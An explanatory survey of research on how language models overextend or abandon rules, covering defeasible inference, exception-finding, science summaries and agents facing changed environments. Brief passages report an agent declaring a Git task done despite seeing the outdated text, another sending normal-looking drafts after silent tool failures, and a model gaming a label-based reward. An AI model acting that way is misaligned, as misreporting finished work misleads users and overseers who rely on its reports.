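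From "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", one can reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, but the conclusion doesn't follow deductively. On patterns like this, the models answered "yes" 80% of the time when asked about reasonable inference and 75% of the time when asked about deduction. They also answered "yes" 75% of the time when the premise was "All cats are cute", from which the conclusion does follow deductively. On average, then, the models hardly distinguished a rule with exceptions from one without. They weren't simply agreeing with everything, since they usually answered "no" when the premises included the statement that Tweety doesn't fly.

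Instructing the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among models that scored above 75% without this instruction, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. In some of the wrong answers that Kirkpatrick and Sterken read, the model treated an exception as refuting the generic statement.

The answer key comes from experts in logic, and other people don't always agree with it. Suppose dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. The experts conclude that Fido is hairy, because the missing leg has nothing to do with hair. But in experiments, people have often resisted applying a rule to an individual that breaks another one. A model that doesn't conclude that Fido is hairy is therefore marked wrong for an answer that many people would give.

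### Writing a rule for the exceptions

In the tests so far, the prompt includes the exceptions or the model has already learned them. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether models can work out a general description of the exceptions from examples. The model receives several small "worlds" and a default rule that some objects break. It must write one formula that defines which objects are "abnormal", so that the default holds for all the others.

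A toy version has two worlds with three animals each, and the default is that every bird flies unless it is abnormal.

| World | Animal | Bird | Swims | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | b | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | c | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | d | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | e | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | f | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Animals b and e break the default, so the formula has to mark both. It may mention only certain properties, here being a bird and swimming. If it could also mention flying, "birds that don't fly" would solve every such problem. These are four candidates:

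| Definition of "abnormal" | Animals marked | Does the default hold for the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is abnormal | None | No |
| Birds | a, b, d, e, f | Yes |
| Animals that swim | b, c, e, f | Yes |
| Birds that swim | b, e, f | Yes |

The last three are *valid*, and "birds that swim" is the best of them because it marks the fewest animals. It marks one animal more than the two that break the default, because the permitted properties can't distinguish f, which flies, from e, which doesn't. Batzoglou measures parsimony by averaging this excess over the worlds, which gives 0.5 here.

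A formula can fail in two ways on new worlds. If a new world contains an ostrich, the exception "birds that swim" doesn't cover it, so the default wrongly implies that it flies. This is overextension, and it makes the formula invalid in that world. If the new world is full of ducks, the formula may remain valid but exempt many birds that do fly, which is overcorrection.

The 600 real problems use letters instead of birds, so knowledge of animals is no help. A typical default is that anything with relation R to an object with property P has property Q. Each world has 9 to 12 objects. Depending on the version of the task, the model sees six to nine worlds on average, and five more are held out. A solver program checks every formula exactly, and a formula counts as valid only if it works in all the worlds of a set. Batzoglou tested eleven models:

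| Model | Valid on worlds shown | Valid on held-out worlds | Excess exceptions per world, shown | Excess exceptions per world, held out | Formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 2.37 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
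| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 61.5% | 1.25 | 2.45 | 22.0 |
| Grok 4 | 89.4% | 59.1% | 1.21 | 2.32 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.9% | 49.6% | 1.23 | 2.13 | 16.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 1.84 | 2.85 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 4.01 | 6.9 |
| Hermes 4 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.80 | 4.71 | 7.4 |

The excess covers valid formulas only, and size is the number of symbols in the formula's structure.

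Most of the 2026 models could write a formula that fit the worlds they saw, but many of these formulas failed on new ones. GPT-5.4 is the extreme case. Its formulas marked very few unnecessary exceptions but were several times longer than the other models', and only 28.5% of those that fit the worlds shown also fit the held-out ones. They seem to have listed special cases instead of capturing what the exceptions had in common. GPT-5.4 was partly following instructions, since it was told to prioritize having few exceptions over having a short formula, but it was also told about the test on new worlds.

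Missing information changed how the formulas failed. When some facts were unknown and the formula had to work whatever they turned out to be, Claude Opus 4.6's validity fell from 99% on the worlds shown to 49% on the held-out ones. When all facts were known, validity fell only from 100% to 87%, but the formulas that stayed valid marked more unnecessary exceptions.

ABD doesn't test whether a model notices exceptions unprompted, because the prompt states that there are some. As with plus and quus, many formulas fit the worlds shown but differ elsewhere, so a failure on a new world doesn't always mean that the model reasoned badly. Sometimes no permitted formula can reach the lower bound for exceptions, as in the toy example, and the excess then overstates how far a model is from the best possible answer.

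### Summaries that broaden a finding

A research finding also has limits because it comes from particular people, doses and periods. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined whether language models keep those limits when they summarize a study. In one trial, a weekly injection of dulaglutide, at either of two doses, improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses and the period.

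Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was a generic, put a result in the present tense ("coffee does not increase" instead of "did not increase") or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its original. These are the results for six of the newer models on 100 medical abstracts:

| Model | Broad conclusion added | Broad conclusion removed | Broad conclusion added when told to avoid inaccuracies |
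|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 2% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 3% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 3% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | 5% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 2% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 3% | 8% |

The errors were overwhelmingly toward broader conclusions. Across the models, an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with it. Overall, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the least random output setting than at a common default.

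Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with people, using 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. Because this is a ratio of odds, the gap in percentages is smaller than it may sound. If 20% of the experts' summaries were broad, about 55% of the models' would be. The comparison didn't include Claude. Writers with more reason to promote a study, such as university press offices, might also overgeneralize more than these experts did.

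The count depends on wording, and a broader claim isn't necessarily false. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% contained a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the summaries' claims. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the dose and duration, while someone deciding whether to drink coffee wants to know what the result means for people in general.

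*Generics in science communication*, a follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models differ in how broadly they interpret scientific generics. So even a summary that repeats a scientist's generic word for word can lead readers to infer a broader claim than the scientist intended.

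## Rules that stop working during an interaction

An *agent*, meaning a model that carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results, is often not told the conditions it is working under. A command that worked in the morning may fail in the afternoon with no explanation. Experimenters reproduce this by letting a strategy succeed, then changing the environment without notice, so that the agent can learn of the change only through feedback from its own actions.

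Feedback is harder to interpret than a condition written in a prompt, because a failure may come from bad luck or the agent's own mistake rather than from a rule that has stopped working. An agent overextends a rule if it keeps calling a tool that no longer works, and overcorrects if it drops a working tool after a single chance failure.

### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

Since the 1940s, psychologists have used tasks in which a rule stops working partway through. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches each card to one of four reference cards by color, shape or number of symbols. The experimenter says only whether each match is right, and changes the rule without warning after a run of correct matches. A *perseverative error* is an incorrect match that follows the previous rule. In reversal-learning tests, the player chooses between options, and the option that used to be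 rewarded stops being rewarded.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave a 64-card version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to 30 people and to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. The rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. When the models read descriptions of the cards and answered directly, they averaged less than one completed run of ten. When they reasoned step by step, they completed 4.6 to 5.0 runs, compared with 4.7 for people. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude made 6.3 perseverative errors per game. This was close to the minimum of about five, because the rule changed five times in a game and a player can usually discover a change only by making an error.

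A low count of perseverative errors can mislead, though. When Gemini answered directly from pictures of the cards, it made only 1.7 of them per game, because it almost never found a rule to persist with.

Hao and colleagues also disguised the test as a classification of alien planetary systems and found the same pattern of results. This makes it less likely that the models were repeating memorized games, although a model could still recognize the structure of the test despite the new labels.

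Newer models do well when the cards are described in text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Its version of the test requires five correct matches in a row, and the score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses used. Eleven people who could see their past moves averaged 0.84, or about six guesses per rule. The best models matched or exceeded the human range on text. Weaker models working from images made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. In some of these errors they returned to a rule that feedback had already ruled out, and in others they overcorrected by abandoning a rule that still held.

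### How many failures justify a switch

In card sorting, the feedback is always accurate, so one "wrong" is enough to eliminate a rule. Most tools are less predictable. Suppose a tool normally succeeds 80% of the time and there is a 10% chance it has permanently failed. Out of 1,000 such jobs, the tool is broken in 100 and intact in 900.

The first attempt fails in all 100 broken cases and in 180 of the intact ones. After one failure, the probability that the tool is broken is therefore 100/280, or about 0.36. A second attempt fails in the same 100 cases and in 36 of the 180, which raises the probability to 100/136, or about 0.74. In general,

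probability of a broken tool after k failures = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

where v is the probability before the first attempt, here 0.1.

The best response also depends on the alternative. Suppose a second tool works only if the first is broken, and the agent has one attempt left. After one failure, retrying the first tool succeeds in 144 of the 280 cases (80% of 180), while switching succeeds in 100. After two failures, retrying succeeds in about 29 of the 136 cases, while switching still succeeds in 100. The agent should therefore persist after one failure and switch after two. The two options are equally likely to succeed when p, the probability that the first tool is broken, satisfies p = 0.8 × (1 − p), which gives about 0.44.

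Per 1,000 jobs, switching too early loses 44 successes in the first situation, and persisting too long loses 71 in the second. A test that rewards only fast switching would favor agents that abandon good tools. The number of failures an agent should tolerate before switching depends on how often tools break. If the initial probability that the tool is broken is 30% instead of 10%, a single failure raises it to 68%, and the agent should switch immediately.

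Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a game on this calculation in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. A key opens a locked chest 80% of the time, but if the lock has changed, only another tool, such as a hammer, works. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a program that switched tools with exactly the probability given by the formula. Unlike researchers who study commercial models, they therefore knew what the model had learned to expect and what it should do.

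For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the formula gives a 21% chance that the lock has changed after one failure and a 57% chance after two. The trained models switched to the hammer 22% and 56% of the time, so they had learned the odds. But the best policy is never to switch after one failure and always to switch after two. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning moved the models toward that policy, to 10% and 77%. For a lock that changes 30% of the time, where switching after one failure is the better choice, it raised the rate of switching at that point from 67% to 84%. Rewarding success therefore moved each decision toward the better choice, rather than making the models more or less likely to switch in general.

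This worked only if the models already switched often enough to be rewarded for it. In another experiment, most of the training games came from a player who switched too late. When a timely switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, models did not learn to switch in any of 90 training runs, and the training made switching even rarer. The small models in the atmospheric-science study had the same trouble with formulas they never produced. With four to eight times more training, models at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs. A model usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none.

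The models in this game have at most 85 million parameters, so the results concern the effect of training on a known expectation, not how leading agents behave.

### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

For agents that do real work, the experimenter first has to find out what they rely on. A random change to a computer may affect nothing the agent uses, or may make the task impossible. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, address this with AGNI, an automated pipeline for agents that type commands at a computer's command line. It works in four steps:

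1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then compares the attempts and lists assumptions that they depend on but the instructions don't guarantee, for example that a certain folder is writable.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, and builds the most promising ones together with an adapted solution.
4. AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original solution now fails, the adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts. Every successful attempt must show an adaptation to the change, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

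The instructions and the grading criteria stay the same, so the original and changed tasks form a matched pair.

One task is to count the log lines that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The change stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters. An ordinary search then finds no matches and gives no error message. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini treated the zero counts as suspect, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent.

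#### The gap and how much disclosure recovers

Singh and colleagues measure success on the original task, on the changed task, and on the changed task when the instructions disclose the change. From these they compute

adaptation gap = original − changed

disclosure gain = disclosed − changed

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

The table shows results on 140 pairs made from the Endless Terminals collection, with five attempts per task. The last column, based on an analysis of the run logs, gives the share of runs on changed tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach.

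| Model | Original task | Changed task | Adaptation gap | Repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 points | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 points | 15.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 points | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 points | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 points | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 points | 40.7% |
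| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 points | 28.1% |
| **Average** | **84.1%** | **53.4%** | **30.7 points** | **22.4%** |

On two other task collections, the average gaps were 26.0 and 16.5 points. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. GPT-5.4 mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the changed ones.

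Disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. For a model with the average gap, that would mean regaining about 22 points and still losing 9. The disclosure describes the change but gives no advice on how to deal with it, so the agents could usually find a workaround once they knew what was wrong. (Stating the right formula in a physics problem also closed most of a gap, but it supplied the replacement as well.)

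The recovery fraction doesn't measure only the failure to notice a change, because disclosure also saves the agent from having to diagnose the problem and lets it plan around it from the start. Some of the gap that remains after disclosure is probably due to extra difficulty, since many changed tasks need more steps than the originals.

#### Seeing, diagnosing and revising

The run logs show where the agents got stuck. GPT-5.5 labeled each step of every run on a changed task according to whether the agent had

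- seen evidence of the change,
- recognized it as unexpected,
- diagnosed its cause, or
- revised its method in a way that cleared the obstacle.

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognized that something was wrong about equally often, in 81% and 80% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the problem in 79% of runs and revised successfully in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok 4.20, a difference that their similar rates of noticing don't explain.

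In one run, Kimi K2.6 noticed a problem but didn't fix it. The task was to restore an updated biography to a website using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The change made Git reuse an old decision and keep the outdated text. The agent read the biography and recognized that it was the old one, but Git listed the conflict as resolved, so the agent saved the file and said the task was done.

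For all seven models, a revision was more likely to lead to success when a diagnosis came first. GPT-5.5's success rate was 96% with a diagnosis and 68% without one, and Grok's rates were 64% and 20%. This doesn't establish that diagnosing caused the success, since a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around.

More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 42% to 62% and narrowed its gap from 44 to 33 points. Kimi's results showed no steady trend.

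#### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Training on ordinary tasks raised its success on original tasks from 36% to 57%, but its success on changed tasks rose only from 7% to 11%, so the adaptation gap grew. When half of the training tasks came from AGNI, success on new changed tasks rose to 28–30%, with no loss on original ones. Requiring the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised success on changed tasks further, to 38%.

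Rewarding those labels directly did little good. One scheme rewarded the model for labeling a step as a diagnosis or revision and then trying a new fix. Under this scheme, the model used those labels soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25%. The reward depended on the label and the commands, not on whether the diagnosis was correct.

### Equivalent tools, only some of which work

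In AGNI, the environment has already changed when a task starts, and the broken assumption comes from earlier runs or from training. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) instead lets the agent learn which tools work during one long session, then changes which ones work. The agent handles a series of requests to schedule meetings. It has three groups of calendar tools, A, B and C, which do the same job under different names, but only one group works at a time. Calls to the others return a bare failure message.

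Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. The session then splits into three versions. In the first, the working group switches back to A; in the second, it switches to C, which has never worked before; and in the third, it stays B. The third version is a control that shows how the agent behaves when the working group doesn't change.

Ye's main score, *set-shifting accuracy*, multiplies together the shares of calendar calls that go to the working group in each period after the first change. GPT-5.5 scored low because it habitually called other groups alongside the working one, not because it failed to adapt to the second change. It scored 0.27 when the working group went back to A and 0.28 in the control, which had no second change. The table separates that habit from the effect of the change, with 16 runs per model in each version.

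| Model | Calls to working group: stays B | Back to A | On to C | Requests completed: stays B | Back to A | On to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 52% | 25% | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 53% | 40% | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 40% | 82% | 17% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 74% | 23% | 80% | 74% | 39% |

After a move to the unfamiliar group C, the completion rate was 11 points lower than in the control for GPT-5.5, 28 points lower for DeepSeek, and about 40 points lower for the other two models. After a return to A, it was barely lower for GPT-5.5 and MiMo. But an agent could have a high completion rate without noticing the change, because calling all three groups every time would complete every request. GPT-5.5 called all three in about half of the requests after the move to C.

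Calling several groups may also be a sensible way to interpret the tools. In two other domains, Ye described the groups either as rival providers of the same information or as parts of a larger picture. On a cloud-storage task with five groups, GPT-5.5 used about one group per request when they were described as rivals and all five when they were described as parts of a larger picture.

DeepSeek's failures look more like persistence. In one run it chose group A at the start and kept calling it after the working group had moved to B and then to C. At the second change it noted that all its calls had failed, took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead, and drafted the email. It did much the same for the next 24 requests without trying another group. The user would have received a normal-looking draft each time.

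An instruction to stick with the last tool that worked and change groups after any failure raised GPT-5.5's mean score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo and Gemini barely improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore follow the working group, but they didn't adopt that policy on their own. The policy is correct in this test because a working tool never fails. With the 80% tool described earlier, it would make an agent switch too soon.

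Ye also tried a failure message that called the tool temporarily unavailable. It made little difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek in samples of four or five runs. The word "temporarily" may have given the agents a reason to try the same tool again later.

### Replaced factors and reversed effects

In the tool test, the agent only has to find out which group works. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to work out a rule for itself, and the rule then changes. In one of the 256 episodes, the agent supervises production and decides how strongly to intervene in each order, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to other machines. It sees eight measurements per order, but only three matter. Before each batch of decisions, it can make up test cases and see what every action would earn.

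About halfway through the interaction, the rule changes without notice. A different measurement replaces one of the three relevant factors, and the effect of a second factor reverses. In the production example, slowing output on a line calls for stronger intervention at first, but rising output does after the change.

The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. The six models that had clearly learned something before the change lost 27 points on average in the first batch after it. By the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

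Wang and colleagues asked each agent which factors mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. These are the results for six of the eight models:

| Model | Overall score | Replacement recognized | Reversal recognized | Same description before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 73.6% | 27.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 57.6% | 21.5% | 21.9% |
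| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 49.2% | 19.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 31.7% | 6.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 13.1% | 1.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 14.7% | 2.0% | 44.3% |

Across all eight models, the agents recognized 33.5% of the replacements and 10.8% of the reversals. The scoring is somewhat stricter for reversals. A replacement counts as two changes, one factor leaving and another entering, and an agent can get credit for either. For a reversal, it must have the direction right both before and after. But the difference remains when a replacement counts only if the agent recognizes both changes. With that scoring, the agents recognized the replacement but not the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and the reversal but not the replacement in 4.1%.

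In the production episode, GPT-6 Sol missed the reversal despite having evidence for it. After the change, it created two test cases that differed only in whether output was falling or rising. The payoffs shifted toward stronger intervention when output was rising, the opposite of the old rule. Its final description named the new factor correctly but kept the old direction for output. It chose the strongest intervention for an order on a line whose output was falling steeply, and lost points because a mild one was best.

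#### Looking for evidence against a rule

*Confirmation bias* is a tendency to look for or favor evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who thinks the rule behind 2, 4, 6 is "even numbers rising by two" learns little from testing 8, 10, 12, which also fits many other rules. Testing 1, 2, 3 could prove the idea wrong. In a changing environment, the corresponding test is to repeat an earlier case and see whether the result has changed.

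AdaExploreBench counts these repeats, and some models made hardly any. GPT-6 Luna repeated 0.7 earlier cases per episode and Gemma 0.1, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Sol, 10 for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek. Within a given model, the agent tended to identify more of the change in episodes with more repeats (a correlation of 0.37). Repeating cases may have helped the agent identify the change, but an agent that already suspects a change also has more reason to repeat old cases. DeepSeek repeated more cases than Gemini but recognized less of the change, so having the contrary evidence wasn't enough to ensure recognition.

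These counts don't establish confirmation bias. An agent may fail to repeat a case because it runs few tests overall, and GPT-6 Luna created 23 test cases per episode, compared with 99 for GPT-6 Sol. They also don't show whether the agent expected a new case to agree with its rule.

Requiring more tests didn't raise scores. When seven of the models had to create test cases before every batch, they created an average of 63 per episode instead of 43, but their average score fell by 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the past batches and their payoffs, which the benchmark normally hides, raised the average score by 10.3 points. The models evidently could learn from informative cases but often didn't create them.

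The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which almost stopped repeating earlier cases when the old batches were visible, and its score fell by 4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on evidence from before the change without checking whether it still held.

Removing the rule change raised the average score by 5.3 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.6. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy also dropped when the rule changed, but it created 99 test cases per episode with the change and 57 without it, so the extra testing may have made up for much of the loss.

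## Rules the experimenter taught by training

Few people outside the companies that build commercial models know what data those models were trained on. When such a model applies a rule too widely, its training data may have included the rule's exceptions thousands of times or never. An experimenter who teaches a model the rule knows every case and exception in the training set, and can remove some of them, train a second model and compare the two. Prompted tests, such as asking whether "birds fly" still holds after mentioning a penguin, can't isolate the effect of particular training examples in this way.

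However, training examples rarely settle where the rule should stop. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it then behaved more broadly as though it were the nineteenth century. The examples fit "use old names for birds" and "answer as people did in the nineteenth century" equally well, much as Kripke's sums fit both plus and quus. We can call the second rule too broad only by reference to an *intended scope*, meaning the set of cases to which the experimenter wants the rule to apply.

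### Exceptions scored against the rule

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, defines overgeneralization in a way that makes the scope explicit. The experimenter starts with a task that a rule solves completely, picks some training cases at random and replaces their answers with wrong ones. After training, the experimenter marks the model against the answers the rule would have given, including on the altered cases. The model overgeneralizes if it is at least as accurate on the altered cases as on the rest. A graded version uses the difference:

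gap = max(0, accuracy on unaltered cases − accuracy on altered cases)

Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions, 200 of them with altered answers. A model gives the rule's answer to 760 of the 800 unaltered questions (95%) and 180 of the 200 altered ones (90%). The gap between these rates is 5 points, so the model has mostly applied the rule to the exceptions too. A model that memorized the whole training set would have a gap of 100 points.

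The measure suits yes-or-no questions, for which the default-answer share is useless because every wrong answer to an exception is the default answer. But like inside minus outside accuracy, the gap is also near zero for a model that guesses at random.

Duneau's models answer questions, such as whether Alice is in the park, about short stories in which people move between places. They build a story's meaning from trained components for its words, and are far smaller and more specialized than a language model. One version, based on simulated quantum circuits, overgeneralized when up to 30% of the training answers were altered and began to memorize exceptions at 40%. A version based on neural networks showed no clear trend. It lost accuracy on new stories even when none of its training answers were wrong, which suggests that it had never properly learned the rule.

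Overgeneralizing is the better outcome in this experiment because the altered answers are errors. They have nothing in common, so a model can reproduce them only by memorizing each one. A low gap therefore shows that a model learned the rule, and a high gap shows that it memorized exceptions, but neither shows whether it can recognize a boundary. Testing that would require exceptions that share some feature that new cases could also have. Duneau suggests something close to this for future work, using exceptions that behave like idioms, in which particular words take on a special meaning when they occur together.

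### How many exceptions a rule survives

Natural languages have exceptions that children learn. *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) defines an exception as an item that meets a rule's condition but doesn't follow the rule. For example, "child" is a noun, but its plural is not "childs". If there are enough exceptions, a learner might do better to give up the rule and memorize the form of every item.

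In 2016 the linguist Charles Yang proposed a threshold for this, the *Tolerance Principle*. Under this principle, a learner will extend a rule covering N items to new ones only if the rule has at most N/ln N exceptions. For N = 100 the limit is 100/4.61, or 21.7, so the rule can have at most 21 exceptions.

The formula comes from comparing two ways of looking up a word. Suppose the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A learner who stores all 100 words in order of frequency and searches from the top needs 19.3 steps on average. A learner with a rule first checks the list of exceptions and applies the rule if the word isn't there. With 21 exceptions, a regular word takes 21 steps and an exception 5.8 on average, so the overall average is

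0.79 × 21 + 0.21 × 5.8 = 17.8 steps

and having a rule is faster. With 24 exceptions the average is 19.8, and memorizing everything is faster. (The exact limit for 100 words is thus 23. N/ln N is an approximation for large N.)

When a rule's exceptions exceed the threshold, a learner may still find narrower rules. According to *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), none of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns for all the others to count as exceptions. On this account, the learner then divides the nouns by gender and sound and looks for a rule within each group, so any rule it finds applies only to that group.

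Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested whether a small language model has such a threshold. They modeled their experiment on one in which 14-month-old infants heard 16 sentences. The formula allows 5.77 exceptions in a set of that size, and the infants learned a word-order rule from 11 regular sentences and 5 exceptions, but not from 10 and 6.

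Friedman and colleagues trained many copies of BabyBERTa, a small model designed for child-sized amounts of text, from scratch on invented words. Regular sentences had three words, ABC, followed by the same words in the order BAC. In exceptions, the second order was ACB. The researchers varied the number of sentences and the share of exceptions, then tested each copy on 1,000 pairs of sentences made of new words. A copy passed a pair if it gave the sentence with BAC a higher probability than the one with CAB, an order that never occurred in training.

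Accuracy fell gradually as exceptions became more common, with no significant drop at the Tolerance Principle's threshold, and often stayed high well beyond it. Repetition also mattered, although the threshold depends only on the number of distinct items. The model learned nothing from 4,000 sentences in four passes through the data, even without exceptions, but learned a good deal in ten.

High accuracy beyond the threshold is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test never compared the rule's order with the exceptions' order. A model that had learned that both BAC and ACB occur would pass. A second experiment avoided this problem by comparing the rule and the exceptions directly. Its rule was that a string of sixteen digits begins with 1, and exceptions began with 0. Accuracy again declined without a significant drop at the threshold.

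These results don't refute the Tolerance Principle as an account of how children learn. BabyBERTa needed thousands of sentences to learn a word-order rule that infants can pick up from eight, so it evidently learns differently. The results do mean that test designers can't use N/ln N as the point at which such a model should abandon a rule. As in Duneau's experiment, nothing about a new item shows whether it is an exception, so the model had no boundary to recognize.

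### Limits learned from what people don't say

Children learn which verbs don't take "-ed", even though parents don't usually list them. One explanation is *statistical preemption*, in which a child who keeps hearing "went" where "goed" would have made sense infers that "goed" is not the way to say it. The rival explanation, *entrenchment*, is that hearing a verb very often in any familiar form makes every new use of it sound wrong. Unlike preemption, entrenchment requires only frequency, not a specific competing form with the same meaning.

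Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, looked for preemption in language models using verbs like "donate". English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books", although "gave the library the books" is fine. They measured *surprisal*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word, and subtracted the average surprisal of the usual form from that of the unusual one. A larger difference, in bits per word, means that the model disfavors the unusual form more strongly.

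The gap was larger for verbs with a clear competitor. In LLaMA-2 7B, it averaged 2.36 bits for 20 verbs with one dominant alternative and 0.91 bits for 20 equally frequent verbs without one. Entrenchment alone would predict similar gaps. But verbs differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also changed the frequencies by *fine-tuning* (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). They used the smallest version of GPT-2 and repeated each run five times.

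| Fine-tuning examples | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Usual form made three times as frequent | +0.73 bits |
| Both forms made equally frequent | −0.43 bits |
| Unusual form made three times as frequent | −0.29 bits |
| Balanced examples of ten other verbs | +0.03 bits |

The first three rows concern the same ten verbs, whose gap started at just over 0.9 bits. Training on more examples of the usual form strengthened the model's preference against the unusual one. Guo and colleagues see further support for preemption in the asymmetry between +0.73 and −0.29, since preemption works through the usual form. They concede that the model's original training also favored the usual form, so one condition reinforced an existing preference while the other opposed it. Oddly, tripling the frequency of the unusual form had less effect than making the two forms equally frequent, though this could happen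 if the unusual form was still the rarer one after tripling.

A restriction learned for "donate" may not carry over to a verb that is new to the model. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested whether models extend a restriction to new words, using adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid", which English speakers rarely put before a noun. They say "the sleeping cat" rather than "the asleep cat". In earlier experiments by Boyd and Goldberg, people extended the restriction to invented adjectives of the same type. Bonial and colleagues had models choose between sentences like "The asneld cat purred" and "The cat that was asneld purred", and repeated the test with invented adjectives that lack the initial "a", such as "blelming". The table shows how often each adjective went before the noun.

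| | Familiar, like "asleep" | Familiar, like "sleeping" | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, like "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
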